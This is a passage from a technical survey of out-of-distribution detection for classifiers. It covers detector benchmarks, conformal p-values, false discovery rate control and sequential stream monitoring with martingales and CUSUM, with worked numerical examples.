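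- **An "anything else" class.** Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
- **Outlier exposure**, which trains the classifier to be unsure about a chosen set of foreign images. This improved the detection of most unseen classes, but it cut the classifier's accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.
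- **Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own parameters.** That uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, so detection got worse with more data from P.

### Can the label be trusted?

Many operators want to know whether to trust the label and don't need to know where the input came from. If a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, it may be sensible to send it to a person even though it comes from P. The perfect detector that Guérin and colleagues simulated would accept that photograph even if the classifier chose the wrong label, while a softmax score might catch the error.

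The same reply applies to some of the foreign inputs that the detectors accepted. The sentence pairs based on image captions have the same three possible labels as the training data, so the model may well have labelled many of them correctly. Li and colleagues themselves say that for mild changes, such as images from a different hospital, users may prefer a model that still works to one that raises an alarm. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 versions of ResNet-50 and 21 detection methods, measures detection separately against ordinary images that the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, which helps to distinguish detecting foreign inputs from detecting classification errors.

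Changing the question makes some false alarms acceptable, but it does little about confident mistakes on unseen classes, such as the dogs among the cats. If the right label isn't on the classifier's list, every label it gives is wrong. The foreign images in the ImageNet experiments were meant to come from unseen classes, so the 66.5% that the softmax score accepted were failures by either standard.

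Li and colleagues recommend instead estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Their criticism of classifiers seems right to me, but by Bayes' rule no detector can determine that probability from x and P alone.

### Near and far sources in 2026

Benchmarks divide foreign sets into "near" ones, which resemble the training images but show other classes, and "far" ones, which differ more obviously. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets include digits, house numbers and textures. Wang and Xiao compared 18 scores under one protocol, and their results include these AUROCs:

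| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.862 | 0.913 | 0.765 | 0.870 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Scale | 0.826 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.965 |

Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the average of all classes to reduce the effect of variation shared by every class. Scale rescales the features before computing the energy score. Scale was the best of the tested scores on ImageNet-1K but the worst in this table on CIFAR-10, so a good result on one benchmark does not reliably predict a good result on another.

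Far sources are now fairly easy to detect on ImageNet-1K, but near ones are not. With Scale, a threshold that caught 95% of far images also rejected 17% of ordinary images. Catching 95% of near images required a threshold that rejected 60% of ordinary images.

Recent improvements have mostly been in detecting inputs from far sources. Hassan and colleagues multiply the energy score by a factor based on the strongest responses in the network's last feature map, which are normally lost when the network averages that map. They also cap unusually large features. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, their detector accepted 13% of foreign images, compared with 36% for energy and 58% for softmax. It was only marginally better than Scale when the foreign images came from CIFAR-100.

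*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark that takes its foreign images from ImageNet-1K's own validation set, is harder still. Across 21 detectors and several networks, the lowest false positive rate at the 95% setting was 64.4%. Scores related to Mahalanobis distance were best or nearly best for every network, while methods that reshape features, the family that includes Scale, did worst. This nearly reverses the order in Wang and Xiao's results for ImageNet-1K.

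Flaws in the test sets also distort the figures. Cleaning eleven popular foreign sets, presumably by removing images that do show a familiar class, lowered the average false positive rate in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* from 22.6% to 12.2%, so some of the apparent misses were probably correct acceptances. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a different mistake, where researchers treat a class as foreign even though the model saw it in training. The score then reflects this contamination rather than the detector's quality.

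### A better score for every input can give a worse ranking

Wang and Xiao also offer a theory of why improvements fail to transfer. They studied methods that move an input's features towards the nearest class before scoring it, on the reasoning that ordinary inputs ought to lie near a class. These methods move foreign inputs too, so they may not improve AUROC, which depends only on how pairs of inputs rank.

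For example, suppose an ordinary image has a familiarity of 0.60 and a foreign image 0.50. If the method raises them to 0.65 and 0.70, both look more familiar, but their order is now wrong. Leaving ties aside, the change in AUROC is exactly

share of pairs that the method corrects − share of pairs that it spoils

In one experiment, a rule chosen on ImageNet-1K raised the AUROC on held-out images from 0.718 to 0.729. The same rule lowered the AUROC in all nine runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it corrected about 0.6% of pairs but introduced errors in 2.0%.

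They also prove that if a method changes the original order of any two inputs, there are distributions P and Q for which it lowers the AUROC. The proof uses a P that always produces one of the two inputs and a Q that always produces the other, so it doesn't show what will happen with real images. The experiment is better evidence, though it covers only one family of methods and the losses were at most about 1.4 percentage points on average.

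### Classifiers trained on one narrow domain

Researchers developed and tuned most of these methods on the varied photographs of CIFAR and ImageNet, as *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) points out. But many real classifiers are trained on only one kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Yang, Kar and colleagues found in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) that such classifiers can be surprisingly bad at detecting images of a completely different kind.

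One study trained classifiers on eight narrow datasets, including tissue, satellite images, food, rocks and yoga poses, and tested them on foreign images, including digits, house numbers, everyday photographs and chest X-rays. With a ResNet-50 and the softmax score, a threshold that caught 95% of the foreign images also rejected, on average, 51% of images of the kind the classifier was trained on. With the energy score, it rejected 53%. The study calls this rate "FPR@95", but many papers use that name for the share of foreign images missed, so the figures are easy to misread.

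The cause seems to be that the classifier discards features its training classes share. The features that distinguish tissue slides from other images don't help to tell one type of tissue from another, so training does not reward the network for keeping them. A house number can then land close to a tissue type in feature space because the network has discarded most of what makes it different. In six of the eight datasets, the features varied in only about as many independent directions as there were classes, although ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. This did not happen with the rock and waste datasets, whose classes contain more varied images.

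The proposed remedy, Teacher-Guided Training, uses a general pretrained model as a teacher:

1. Compute DINOv2's features for each training image.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class averages. What remains describes style, texture and other differences within classes.
3. Train the classifier to predict both the label and these remaining features.
4. Discard DINOv2 and use the classifier with any of the usual scores.

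The Mahalanobis score benefited most clearly. The table gives the share of ordinary images rejected at a threshold that catches 95% of foreign ones, averaged over the eight datasets:

| Network that supplies the features | Foreign images from another domain | Unseen classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, with the teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |
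| DINOv2 alone | 1.1% | 81.2% |

DINOv2 alone is by far the best at detecting images from another domain, so an operator who can run a second network may not need the special training for this. But it is the worst at detecting unseen classes of tissue or rock, where knowledge of the familiar classes helps. Even with the teacher, detecting nearly all images from unseen classes means rejecting more than half of ordinary images.

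### Forte and the other images in the test

*FORTE* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) combines three pretrained networks: CLIP, which learned to match images with text, and DINOv2 and ViT-MSN, which learned from images without labels. The method needs no classifier. It describes an image by where its features lie among those of ordinary reference images, then measures how rare that description is, as DoSE does with its statistics.

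The description consists of four statistics for each network. Let r_j be the distance from reference image j to its k-th nearest neighbour among the reference images, and let ρ be the corresponding distance for the test image. The main text defines the statistics as follows:

| Statistic | Value for a test image |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the image lies within r_j of at least one reference image j, otherwise 0 |
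| Recall | Share of reference images within ρ of the test image |
| Density | Recall divided by k |
| Coverage | 1 if the nearest reference image is closer than ρ, otherwise 0 |

Whether Forte is a single-sample test depends on which neighbours determine ρ. If they were reference images, recall would be the same for every input, because exactly k reference images lie within the distance to the k-th nearest one, and density and coverage would be constant too. These three statistics can distinguish between inputs only if ρ is the distance to other test images.

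For example, suppose the reference images have a single feature with values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, k is 1, and a test image lies at 1.4. If the only other test image is at 1.5, then ρ is 0.1, and both recall and coverage are 0. If the other image is at 9, then ρ is 7.6, and both are 1. The image at 1.4 has not changed, and its precision is 1 in both cases. If it is the only test image, ρ is undefined.

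Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that recall and coverage make Forte a two-sample test, and say that using only precision and density would make it a single-sample one. For density, this is true only under the definition in their appendix, which differs from the one in the main text and counts the reference images that have the test image within their own distance r_j. The appendix also takes the neighbours for coverage from the training images, but coverage is then always 1, even though their theorem puts it near 0 for foreign images. So at least the version of Forte in the main text is not a pure single-sample test.

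This matters for Forte's results, which are far better than those of the other methods. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Forte had an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.569 for DoSE. On SSB-Hard, one of the near sets for ImageNet-1K, it reached 0.950, while Scale reached 0.774 in Wang and Xiao's tests. Some of this improvement surely comes from the pretrained networks. But a benchmark also contains many images from the same foreign collection, and the similarity between them can reduce ρ. A single foreign image among ordinary ones would not have these neighbours, so its ρ could be large.

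An operator could remove the dependence by always measuring ρ against the same stored set of ordinary images. Each verdict would then depend on only one new input, but the published AUROCs might not apply.

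## What does a false-alarm guarantee mean for a single decision?

Every score needs a threshold, and a designer who has never seen Q can set it only from ordinary inputs. Conformal inference, a standard way to do this, turns any score into a p-value with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. It works without knowing P or assuming anything about the model behind the score.

### A rank among held-out inputs

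Set aside n inputs from P that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and compute their scores. Then compute the score s of the test input x. If x also comes from P, the n + 1 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Leaving ties aside, s is then among the k highest of the n + 1 scores with probability k/(n + 1). The conformal p-value expresses this rank as a fraction:

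p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

Suppose 20 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as x. Then p = 21/1000 = 0.021. A test that rejects when p is at most 0.05 rejects x if its score is among the 50 highest of all 1,000, which happens to an ordinary input 5% of the time. Ties can only lower that rate.

The 1 in the numerator counts x itself. Without it, an input that scored above the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, which would imply that no ordinary input could score that high. Counting x makes the smallest possible p-value 0.001 when there are 999 calibration inputs.

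The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which can easily fail. If the 999 calibration inputs are video frames from ten scenes, a frame from an eleventh scene is not exchangeable with them, even if all the scenes are ordinary. The false-alarm rate could then be far from 5%.

A p-value of 0.001 means that an ordinary input would score this high about once in a thousand times. It doesn't mean that x has a 99.9% probability of being foreign. By Bayes' rule, that probability also depends on Q and on the share of foreign inputs.

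### The luck of one calibration set

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over test inputs and calibration sets. An operator usually has only one calibration set, and if its scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for as long as the detector is in use. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) calls the average guarantee marginal validity and distinguishes it from calibration-conditional validity, which concerns the operator's particular set.

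For continuous scores, the false-alarm rate for a given calibration set follows a known distribution, Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k is the highest rank that the test rejects. With 999 calibration inputs, it gives these figures:

| Nominal false-alarm rate | Standard deviation of the actual rate | Range that covers 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 percentage points | 3.9% to 6.2% |
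| 1% | 0.3 percentage points | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 percentage points | 0.005% to 0.3% |

At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the variation in the actual rate is tolerable for most purposes. At 0.1%, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and the actual rate may be three times the nominal rate or a small fraction of it.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked this on real images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. They divided about 530,000 house numbers from SVHN into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and measured each set's false-alarm rate on the remaining images. At a nominal rate of 10%, the 53 rates varied almost exactly as the formula predicts.

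An operator who wants more certainty about the false-alarm rate can reject fewer inputs. With 999 calibration inputs, rejecting an input only if its score ranks in the top 41, rather than the top 50, keeps the actual rate below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues provide a p-value adjustment that gives this kind of guarantee for every threshold at once, so the operator can choose the threshold after seeing the scores. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

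Even the stronger guarantee is an average over ordinary inputs. Suppose one ordinary photograph in ten has a plain background, and a detector rejects half of these and none of the others. Its overall false-alarm rate is the guaranteed 5%, but for someone who uploads an ordinary photograph with a plain background, the rate is 50%.

### How many alarms are right?

When an alarm sounds, the operator wants to know how likely it is to be right. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 inputs are foreign, and that the test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power. It raises about 500 false alarms, from the 9,990 ordinary inputs, and 9.5 correct ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are right. In general, with α again the share of foreign inputs,

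share of alarms that are right = α × power / [α × power + (1 − α) × false-alarm rate]

For half of the alarms to be right at the same power, the false-alarm rate would have to be just under 0.1%. A calibration set of 999 inputs is barely large enough for this. A test that rejects only inputs scoring above the whole calibration set still raises about ten false alarms on average. Even if the score always ranked foreign inputs highest, only about half of the alarms would be right.

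Benchmarks usually contain a much larger share of foreign inputs than this. One of the datasets used by Bates and colleagues has 492 fraudulent credit card payments and 284,315 ordinary ones, but they made frauds 10% of every test set. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power, 68% of the alarms in such a test set would be for actual frauds, compared with about 3% at the dataset's own share of frauds.

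AUROC doesn't show this problem because it compares one foreign input with one ordinary input, so it doesn't depend on how common foreign inputs are. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power has an AUROC of 0.99 if the scores of both kinds of input follow normal distributions with equal spread, but fewer than 2% of its alarms are right in the example above.

AUROC also averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones that no operator would accept. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, compare two artificial scores that both have an AUROC of 0.9. Their formulas give these values:

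| False-alarm rate | Power of score A | Power of score B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 93% |
| 5% | 37% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 46% |

With 10 foreign inputs in 10,000 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, each score raises about ten false alarms. Score B also flags four or five of the foreign inputs, while score A will probably flag none.

Something similar happens with real images. In the comparison by Bomatter and colleagues, the typicality score had an AUROC of 0.79 for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. The test data contained more than twice as many house numbers as CIFAR-10 images, yet most of the 150 images it ranked as most suspicious were ordinary CIFAR-10 images. An operator who could check only 150 images would have found mostly false alarms.

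### Controlling false discoveries

With many inputs to judge at once, we can limit the share of alarms that are false. The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected share of ordinary inputs among those that a procedure rejects, counting the share as zero when it rejects nothing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR below a chosen target:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m inputs and sort them from smallest to largest.
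2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most target × k/m.
3. Reject the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

Among m inputs, a threshold of t rejects at most about m × t ordinary ones. If the test rejects k inputs at that threshold, a fraction of roughly m × t/k of the rejections are false. The procedure uses the largest threshold that keeps this estimate within the target.

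For example, suppose ten inputs have p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.031, 0.075, 0.21, 0.34, 0.46, 0.58, 0.77 and 0.91, and the target is 20%. The thresholds are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and so on up to 0.20. The fourth p-value is below its threshold and no later one is, so the procedure rejects the first four inputs. If the other nine p-values had all been above 0.2, the procedure would have accepted the input with p-value 0.075.

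Whether the procedure rejects an input therefore depends on the other inputs in its batch. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated this by keeping an anomalous input's p-value fixed while changing the rest of the batch. The procedure rejected the input 75% of the time when the batch had 24 ordinary inputs, and 45% of the time when it had 249. Replacing nine of those 249 with other anomalies raised the rate to 70%.

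Conformal p-values that share a calibration set are not independent, because a set with unusually low scores makes every test input look more suspicious. The correlation between any two is only 1/(n + 2), but the effect accumulates over a large batch. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR on average over calibration sets. Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of the p-values to test the whole batch at once, assumes independence and so gives too many false alarms. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, its false-alarm rate is about 20% instead of the nominal 5%.

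FDR control also needs a large calibration set when foreign inputs are rare. With 10,000 inputs, a target FDR of 10% and 999 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure must reject at least 100 inputs together to reject any. Ten foreign inputs are too few to meet that minimum by themselves, however good the score, but using 9,999 calibration inputs would lower it to 10.

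For a single isolated input (m = 1), this procedure reduces to the ordinary single-sample test, which rejects x if its p-value is at most the target. If we apply it separately to each of the 10,000 inputs in the base-rate example, with a target of 5%, the FDR guarantee holds. About 500 decisions have a false share of 100%, and nearly all the others raise no alarm and count as zero, so the average false share is 5% even though more than 98% of the alarms are false.

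Even in a large batch, the FDR describes the list of alarms as a whole, not any particular alarm. *The edge of discovery* (Soloff, Xiang and Fithian, 2022) repeated the original simulations of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target of 5%. In some settings, the rejected input with the largest p-value was a false discovery more than 30% of the time. The stronger alarms were false less often, which kept the average low.

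For a single input, the relevant quantity is the local false discovery rate, the probability that an input with exactly this p-value is ordinary. Calculating it with Bayes' rule requires the share of foreign inputs and the distribution of their p-values. Soloff and colleagues offer a procedure that requires neither and limits the chance that the weakest alarm is false. However, it assumes the p-values are independent, and it too uses the whole list of p-values to set its threshold.

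### Several tests on one input

A single input can still have several p-values if we apply several tests to it. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, combine two. One is the typicality test. The other is Rao's score test, which is based on the same quantity gᵀF⁻¹g as the gradient method of Choi, Yoon and colleagues. They compute a p-value for each test from held-out images and combine them with Fisher's method:

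X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂)

If the two p-values are independent and x is ordinary, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which exceeds 9.49 5% of the time. Two p-values of 0.08 give X² = 10.1 and a combined p-value of 0.039, so two weak signals can add up to a rejection. But p-values of 0.03 and 0.9 combine to 0.12, so an uninformative test can also drown out a useful one. Both effects appear in their results:

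| Model | Training set and foreign set | AUROC, typicality | AUROC, score test | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | Clothing, digits | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Glow | Clothing, digits | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The theoretical case for combining the score and typicality tests is weaker for one input than it looks. In the paper's example, a source produces lists of standard normal values with the minus signs removed, and the score test catches it while the typicality test misses it. But the example uses two inputs, and with one, both statistics depend only on the sum of the squared values, so both tests miss the source. The better evidence comes from a PixelCNN++ trained on clothing, for which the two p-values looked independent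 on ordinary images.

Fisher's method assumes that the two tests are independent. If they always gave the same p-value, the method would reject 9.3% of ordinary inputs at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Bonferroni's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the nominal level however the tests are related. It is one of four rules that *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) uses to combine p-values from different layers of a language model.

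Bomatter and colleagues avoid the assumption in another way. Their score is the larger of two ranks, and if the two statistics were independent, it would exceed 0.95 for nearly 10% of ordinary images. To correct for this, they compute the two ranks from half of the calibration images and use the other half to estimate the distribution of the larger rank. With 5,000 calibration images and 90% confidence, their proof guarantees only that the actual rate is at most 18% when the nominal rate is 5%. But the larger rank is also a score, so the conformal argument applies directly to the second half, and the rate should vary by only about 0.4 percentage points. Their measured rates were close to the nominal ones.

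Bergamin and colleagues also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to whole test sets. It controlled the FDR for models trained on clothing, but for models trained on CIFAR-10 it did so only when the target FDR was above a certain level. They attribute this to the lower AUROC, although the guarantee does not depend on AUROC. A possible cause is that their p-values omit the added 1. An ordinary image that scores above every held-out image then gets a p-value of zero, so the procedure flags it at any target. These few errors would make up a larger share of the alarms from a weak detector, which raises fewer correct ones.

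The formula can also combine the p-values of one input. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proposes a rule of this kind for several statistics of the same image. Any rejection is false for an ordinary image, so the rule limits the false-alarm rate, not the share of alarms that are wrong.

Jayawardana, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection*, calculate the p-value using permutations instead of a formula. They describe each image by several scores, such as its distance to the nearest training images and the error in reconstructing it. They measure how similar the images are within each of two groups, one familiar and one new, and shuffle the images between the groups 3,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the groups are at least as uniform as the real ones. This method doesn't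 assume anything about how the scores depend on one another.

They present the method as a test of whether "a new sample" is foreign, but in their experiments on digits, photographs and bacteria, a sample is a group of 100 images. Most comparisons between strains of bacteria gave significant differences, except those between strains of the same species. The method does not work on one image, because a group of one has no pairs to compare. If we instead shuffle a single score among n calibration scores, it can take only n + 1 positions, and the permutation test's p-value is the conformal p-value.

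### Validity without power

None of these guarantees concerns power. A test that ignores the input and rejects 5% of images at random has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% and a power of 5% against every source. Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that a procedure that never rejects anything controls the FDR at every target. A conformal test based on low likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model would also have the guaranteed false-alarm rate, but it would probably miss nearly every house number.

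Stronger guarantees can also reduce power. In one simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach with 1,000 calibration inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found 56% of the anomalies, but its FDR exceeded the target for 31% of calibration sets. Adjusting the p-values for 90% confidence reduced that 31% to 2% or less, but the procedure then found only 0.1% of the anomalies. With 5,000 calibration inputs, the adjustment reduced the share of anomalies found much less, from 61% to 48%.

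Bates and colleagues ran the same detector on seven datasets, using ordinary conformal p-values and an FDR target of 20%. The average FDR was at or below the target on six datasets and negligibly above it on the seventh. The detector found 98% of the outliers on Shuttle, 68% on credit card fraud, 42% on handwritten digits, 1% on Cover and 0% on ALOI.

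## When does watching a stream help, and when does it hide a bad input?

A deployed model usually receives inputs one at a time, so an operator can judge each input as it arrives and also watch the stream as a whole. Watching the stream helps when a change affects many inputs. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) mentions two such changes, a hospital replacing a scanner and a camera lens degrading. Watching the stream helps much less when a few out-of-distribution inputs arrive among many ordinary ones.

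### One window at a time

The simplest stream test runs a batch test on each window of inputs. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several such tests. The best one passes each image through the classifier and keeps the softmax probability of every class. For each class, it uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the probabilities in the window with those of held-out ordinary images. Ten classes give ten p-values, which it combines using a Bonferroni correction.

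Dadalto and colleagues tested the same scores on single images and on windows. They used an ImageNet classifier and a foreign set of classes outside ImageNet, and compared the scores in each window with those of 1,000 ordinary images. These are some of their AUROCs for windows in which every image is foreign:

| Score | One image | Window of three |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen detectors, combined by Fisher's method | 0.930 | 0.957 |
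| Energy | 0.887 | 0.934 |
| Softmax | 0.841 | 0.890 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.739 | 0.776 |
| A score based on gradients | 0.844 | 0.674 |

With windows of eight images, the combined score perfectly separated foreign windows from ordinary ones. The gradient score got worse with three images, possibly because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance doesn't show which way the scores shifted, so a window of unusually familiar images can score as high as a window of unfamiliar ones.

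Testing many windows also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, twenty independent windows of ordinary inputs produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the tests fixes this, but Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that the correction becomes too conservative when the tests depend on one another.

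### Evidence that accumulates

A sequential test avoids the problem by keeping a running total of the evidence. Take the earlier example in which P is the standard normal distribution and Q is the same curve shifted to a mean of 0.5. The test starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by q(x)/p(x) after every input x. In logarithms, each input adds

log [q(x)/p(x)] = 0.5x − 0.125

While inputs come from P, the ratio q(x)/p(x) averages 1, so the capital behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Such a process is a test martingale if it starts at 1 and never becomes negative. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the stream runs. Raising an alarm when the capital reaches 20 therefore keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%.

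When inputs come from the foreign source, the average of 0.5x − 0.125 is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125 nats per input. An alarm requires ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so it takes roughly 24 inputs. By the 25th input, this test has raised an alarm about 60% of the time. A batch test fixed in advance at 25 inputs has 80% power, as calculated earlier, but it allows only one look at the data.

The classifier has already labelled every input that arrived before the alarm. If someone has acted on those labels, the alarm comes about 24 inputs too late.

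### A change after a long quiet period

The delay can be far longer if the change comes late. On ordinary inputs, 0.5x − 0.125 averages −0.125, so the log of the capital falls steadily. After 1,000 ordinary inputs it is about −125 nats, and a foreign source that arrives then needs about 1,024 inputs to trigger the alarm instead of 24.

*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) shows such a loss on real data. A martingale that started at 1 ended at 0.0142 after processing 9,298 handwritten digits in random order. Vovk describes this loss as what one gives up for a chance to detect a change.

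CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a much older procedure that limits the loss. It never lets the running total fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log [q(xₙ)/p(xₙ)])

It raises an alarm when Wₙ reaches log c, which happens when the capital has grown by a factor of c since some earlier moment. Losses from a long quiet period therefore no longer matter.

The guarantee is weaker, however. CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, and Vovk proves only that the average wait for the first one is at least c inputs, which is just 20 inputs when c = 20. With c = 10,000, the average wait is at least 10,000 inputs, and the test detects the shift of 0.5 about 70 inputs after the shift begins, whenever that is. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) treats the lifetime false-alarm probability and the average wait as two separate standards. An operator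 who can investigate a false alarm once a month would probably prefer the average-wait standard, because it allows faster detection of shifts that begin late in the system's life.

### Betting on p-values

These calculations assume that P and Q are known. A conformal test martingale needs neither, because it bets on conformal p-values. In its original form, it computes each p-value by ranking the new score among all the scores seen so far. If the inputs are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

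Before each input, the gambler chooses a betting function f that is never negative and averages 1 over that interval, then multiplies the capital by f(p). For example, f(p) = 1.5 − p multiplies the capital by 1.48 if p is 0.02 and by 0.6 if p is 0.9. *Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes a standard method, the Simple Jumper, which spreads the capital over several straight-line bets like this one and keeps moving a little of it between them. If the alarm goes off when the capital reaches 100, the probability of ever having a false alarm is at most 1%.

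A straight-line bet misses changes that leave the average p-value at one half. If the score is x itself, the narrow source from earlier, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, is one example, because its p-values all lie close to 0.5. Hallberg Szabadváry therefore adds curved bets. One of them, f(p) = 6p(1 − p), multiplies the capital by nearly 1.5 on each draw from the narrow source, so eight draws raise it above 20.

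Neither of these bets can raise an alarm on one input, because neither multiplies the capital by more than 1.5. If a gambler instead stakes everything on p being at most 0.05, the capital rises to 20 if p is that low and falls to zero otherwise. This is the ordinary single-sample test at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the gambler can play it only once. Repeating it for every input gives up the lifetime guarantee.

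Even with a stream, a better score detects a shift from fewer inputs. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, study a bet on whether new scores tend to rank higher than ordinary ones. The bet's signal is the score's AUROC minus 0.5, and the number of inputs needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of that signal. A score with an AUROC of 0.6 therefore needs about sixteen times as many inputs as one with an AUROC of 0.9.

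### Alarms about harmless changes

A martingale of this kind reacts to any change it can detect, including a run of ships in front of a harbour camera that the classifier labels correctly. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead monitor the model's errors. Their test works as follows:

1. Use labelled data from before deployment to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's original error rate.
2. As true labels arrive for new inputs, update a lower confidence bound on the current error rate. This bound has to hold at all times simultaneously.
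3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

If the error rate has not risen by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm stays below a chosen level. The test needs true labels for at least some inputs, although they may arrive late. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the detection delay is shorter when the model's average loss rises more.

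This test can miss serious errors if they are rare. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary inputs and every foreign input, and 1% of the stream is foreign. Its overall error rate rises from 5% to only 5.95%. If the test's tolerance is five percentage points, this increase counts as harmless.

### One bad input among many

Averaging scores can also hide a bad input. Suppose one of a hundred inputs scores six standard deviations above the mean and the rest are ordinary. A single-sample test catches it immediately, since an ordinary input scores that high about once in a billion times. But the average of the hundred scores rises by only 0.06 standard deviations. The standard error of that average is 0.1, so the rise is only 0.6 standard errors, which is unremarkable.

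CUSUM does little better if it is designed for a shift of 0.5. The extreme input adds 2.9 nats to the running total, well below the 9.2 needed for an alarm at c = 10,000. On average, the next 23 ordinary inputs cancel that increase.

If 1% of a long stream is foreign in this way, the average eventually reveals it. The average rises by 0.06 while its standard error shrinks as 1/√n, so the rise reaches three standard errors after 2,500 inputs, 25 of them foreign. If only one input in a thousand is foreign, this takes 250,000 inputs.

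The table compares the two kinds of test when the foreign scores have a standard deviation of 1. The single-sample test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Mean of the foreign scores | Share of the stream that is foreign | Power of the single-sample test | Inputs until the average is 3 standard errors high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All | 0.5% | 36 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% | 360,000 |
| 6 | All | 99.8% | 1 |
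| 6 | 1% | 99.8% | 2,500 |

Averaging over the stream works best when every input gives weak evidence of being out-of-distribution, while the single-sample test works best when a few inputs give strong evidence. Neither method helps much in the case shown in the second row.

Rabanser and colleagues measured this dilution on real images. They altered 10%, 50% or all of the images in sets from MNIST and CIFAR-10, by adding noise, rotating them or making them adversarial, for example. These are the shares of changes that their best test detected at a 5% false-alarm rate:

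| Share of images affected | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 14% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Even the last row stays below 100% because some of the alterations were very mild. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection, which judges images individually, may suit the 10% case better. They also say their tests cannot show whether any particular image is foreign.

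A moving average can also hide a single bad input. In another experiment, Dadalto and colleagues gradually worsened the quality of ImageNet photographs and averaged the scores over a sliding window of 64. The average had a correlation of 0.96 with the classifier's hidden accuracy across 19 kinds of damage, so it is a good gauge of general decline. But a single score six standard deviations from the mean would move such an average by only 0.75 standard errors.

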